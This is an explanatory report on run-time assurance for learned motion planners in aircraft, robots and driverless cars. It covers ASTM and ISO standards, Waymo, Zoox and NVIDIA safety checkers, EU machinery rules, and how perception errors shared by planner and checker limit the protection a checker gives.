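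Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, pairs a complex controller with a separate safety check. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the system's safe controller is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. The complex controller in such a design can be a neural network or a human pilot.

The standards organisation ASTM adopted this pattern for drones and calls it run-time assurance. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) defines a "complex function" as any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, which includes most machine learning. Four other parts surround the complex function.

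- The input manager validates the incoming data and checks them for consistency.
- The safety monitor looks for misbehaviour.
- The switch determines whose output reaches the aircraft.
- The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

The designer must have enough evidence that these four parts work, but doesn't need the same evidence for the complex function.

In a robot with a learned sampler, the whole search can be treated as the complex function. The monitor is then a collision check on the finished path, and the recovery function is the last stopping manoeuvre that passed this check. If assured software runs the final check, the thousands of checks inside the search don't need the same level of assurance, so the assured software can be much smaller than the planner.

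### What the pattern demands

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the current edition of the standard. The parts surrounding the complex function must meet the assurance level that the function's job would require. If that job requires level A, the strictest in aviation, the monitor and the recovery function must meet level A. The pattern keeps the same standard of evidence but applies it to software that is simple enough to meet it.

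The designer must also show that a suitable monitor and recovery function exist at every operating point. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. For example, if engineers have verified a car's emergency stop only on dry roads, the car may not drive on ice, even if its network handles ice well.

The monitor must act early enough for the recovery to work. In the earlier replanning example, the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose its sensors take 0.1 s, the monitor 0.05 s and the brakes 0.15 s to respond. The car travels another 3 m in those 0.3 s, so the monitor has to switch to the recovery controller while at least 13 m of free road remain. A larger threshold allows for longer delays but causes more unnecessary stops, and the car may switch rapidly back and forth between the two controllers.

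The 2017 edition of the standard called for manufacturers to keep false alarms low because false alarms undermine users' confidence. It also described repeated recoveries during one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. With a learned sampler, a rising number of rejected plans could be an early sign that the robot has left the conditions the sampler was trained for.

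The monitor also has to keep working when the part it supervises sends it bad input. Nagarajan and colleagues warn that unassured data must not corrupt the monitor. For instance, a trajectory with a missing waypoint could crash a carelessly written monitor, and a network running on the same processor could take up the computing time the monitor needs.

The safe action is often the hardest part to provide. One approach is to verify the backup controller in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification, so the backup can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. Replanning from one checked stop to the next relies on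 the same idea.

### What the driving companies say they check

Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative model produces the car's trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. This layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, gave a reason for caution: "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

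Waymo's validation layer also uses AI techniques, such as reinforcement learning, so it is likely to be much harder to verify than the simple checker in the Simplex architecture. In these two accounts, Waymo doesn't list the limits, explain what the car does after a rejection, or say how often the layer intervenes.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, gives its checker more independence. Zoox (2026) describes an extra layer of collision checking that uses "its own perception and algorithms" to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) adds that this layer processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning, in parallel with the main software. Zoox doesn't explain there whether the checker and the main system use the same sensors or how much of the main planner is learned.

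NVIDIA supplies carmakers with software that includes a diffusion model for trajectories. Its Alpamayo models turn camera video into 64 waypoints covering the next 6.4 s (NVIDIA, 2026). The diffusion part proposes accelerations and curvatures, and a simple vehicle model turns these into positions. The trajectory therefore obeys that vehicle model, for the same reason DiTree's edges do. The published models are too large to run in cars and are used to train smaller ones, which NVIDIA expects in production vehicles around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

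A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows a conventional driving system beside the learned one. Safety guardrails lead to either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", where E2E (end-to-end) refers to a model that goes from sensor data to a trajectory. In a later article, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions and lists automatic emergency braking and collision warning among its active safety features. Neither document specifies the tests a plan must pass to be validated.

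Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has described a related design called "Proposer-Ranker", which proposes a broad set of possible behaviours and ranks them. Ranking alone could still select the least bad of several unsafe proposals, as PRESTO did when all its trajectories collided. The system also needs rules that can reject every proposal, and Aurora refers to clear rules in the traffic code that every driver must obey.

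### Arms, forklifts and their safety controllers

Industrial arms had a similar split between proposer and check long before they had learned planners. A separate safety controller can limit the arm's speed and working area or stop it, whatever program is moving it. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, sets requirements for such safety functions. Its 2025 edition makes those requirements more explicit and includes earlier guidance on robots that share their space with people. All of these requirements still apply when a network replaces a uniform sampler.

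These functions mainly protect people, so they don't replace the planner's collision check. An arm can hit a shelf while staying within its permitted speed and working area. PACS, the research system by Römer and colleagues, comes closer to a full check of a learned proposer because it tests each piece of the arm's trajectory together with a stop.

NVIDIA's safety system for robots gives AI a different role. In NVIDIA's example, a forklift loading trailers often slows down or stops because its own sensors register the trailer walls as obstacles. To avoid this, fixed cameras and AI perception check the loading area for people, and a small program on an isolated part of the chip mutes the forklift's onboard safety system while nobody is there. The program switches the onboard system back on if a worker enters, or if a separate monitor detects a blocked camera or images unlike the training data.

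TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, inspected this safety concept. Unlike a learned sampler, which can only propose a motion, the learned part of this system can remove a protection. If the cameras miss a worker and the monitor detects nothing wrong, the forklift keeps driving with its onboard safety system muted.

### What the standards and the law ask

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe. NVIDIA's forklift is an example of the first, and a learned sampler whose output goes through a conventional check is an example of the second. The report offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. In June 2026, NVIDIA, which helps lead work on the follow-up specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, described it as upcoming.

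ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers safety-related systems that use AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 allows engineers to assign the strictest requirements to a checker and much weaker ones to the component it checks, provided the two are sufficiently independent. This matters more for a network than for most software, because a network can run without a fault and still propose a dangerous path.

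NVIDIA says the written explanations Alpamayo produces with its trajectories support the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800. The explanations may help an engineer find out why a trajectory was bad, but they don't test whether it is safe.

The EU Machinery Regulation covers robot arms and warehouse vehicles but not ordinary cars. Under the text as corrected in July 2023, it applies from 20 January 2027. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. A check on every finished path can enforce the movement limits, whatever the network proposes.

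### Does the sampler count as a safety component?

A learned sampler is usually not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation. The regulation defines a safety component as hardware or software that a company sells separately to perform a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk, and whose failure would endanger people. A sampler's purpose is to find paths sooner, and the separate check reduces the risk.

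A manufacturer that replaces the geometric checker with a network such as ClearanceNet puts machine learning inside the safety function, which a learned sampler alone does not do. This matters because the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. The wording leaves open whether this requirement covers a network that stops learning before it is sold.

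Regardless of the legal category, an engineer can test whether the robot's safety depends on the sampler by assuming that the network returns the worst possible output on every call. If the robot would still be safe, the safety case doesn't depend on the network. Several systems in earlier sections would fail this test, including planners that check only separate points along each edge and those with error margins calibrated on one network's plans. For these systems, the engineer should either improve the check or treat the network as part of the safety function.

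### When one perception error defeats both parts

The most serious objection to the pattern is that the proposer and the checker often rely on the same perception, so both can miss the same obstacle, as with the glass door in the previous section. The check then adds almost no protection in the cases where it matters most.

Suppose a planner makes one dangerous proposal every 10,000 km on average. A fraction β of these proposals come from perception errors that the checker shares, so it misses all of them. It also misses a fraction m of the rest, so the total fraction that passes is β + (1 − β)m. The table shows the average distance between dangerous plans that pass the check.

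| Share of errors in common (β) | Checker misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Checker misses 1 in a million of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million km | 10 billion km |
| 0.1% | 5 million km | 10 million km |
| 1% | 910,000 km | 1 million km |
| 10% | 99,000 km | 100,000 km |

If even 1% of the errors are shared, making the checker a thousand times better at catching the others increases the distance by only 10%. Reducing the shared errors would help much more.

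Waymo's account suggests that its trajectory generator and validation layer share some perception. One component combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a second interprets camera images. Both feed a single decoder, which generates the trajectories and the signals for validating them. Using three kinds of sensor reduces the chance that one sensor fault hides an object, but it doesn't protect against a mistake in the shared network. Waymo doesn't state whether the validation layer has other inputs.

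Zoox gives the checker its own perception system. The checker's task can also be easier, since it only has to detect that something is in the way, not recognise what it is. But geometry alone may not be enough in busy traffic, and Zoox's checker also uses some deep learning. The checker and the main system could still fail together, because networks trained on similar data may make similar mistakes and dense fog can degrade several sensors at once.

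Another approach is to monitor the inputs. ASTM's input manager compares independent measurements, and NVIDIA's monitor looks for unfamiliar images. These methods can detect a failing sensor or a dark warehouse, but they may not detect when a network gives a confident but wrong output for a clear image.

The checker can also avoid relying on the planner's predictions. In a 2025 recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Zoox said its cars could predict too confidently that a vehicle creeping out of a driveway would continue into their lane. If that vehicle stopped instead, the Zoox car might not be able to avoid a collision. A checker that allowed for every motion the other vehicle could physically make would avoid this error, but it would brake more often.

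Recalls from 2026 show that independent perception would not be enough either. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road, so the error was in the response. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones, partly because they might not recognise the zones. Better perception could help there, but the report also lists the priority the software gave to avoiding other hazards as a cause.

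Zoox recalled all 105 of its robotaxis in July 2026 because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) reports that one of the cars had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. A checker can enforce only the rules its designers gave it, so even a perfect collision checker, which looks for things the car could hit, might let a car drive into smoke.

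Zoox estimates a collision rate for the whole system from simulation and road driving, and uses closed courses for perception problems that are hard to simulate. This approach can include errors shared by the proposer and checker, provided the tests reproduce them. Multiplying failure rates measured separately for each would miss those errors. As The Next Web notes, Zoox has not published its fleet's current collision rate.
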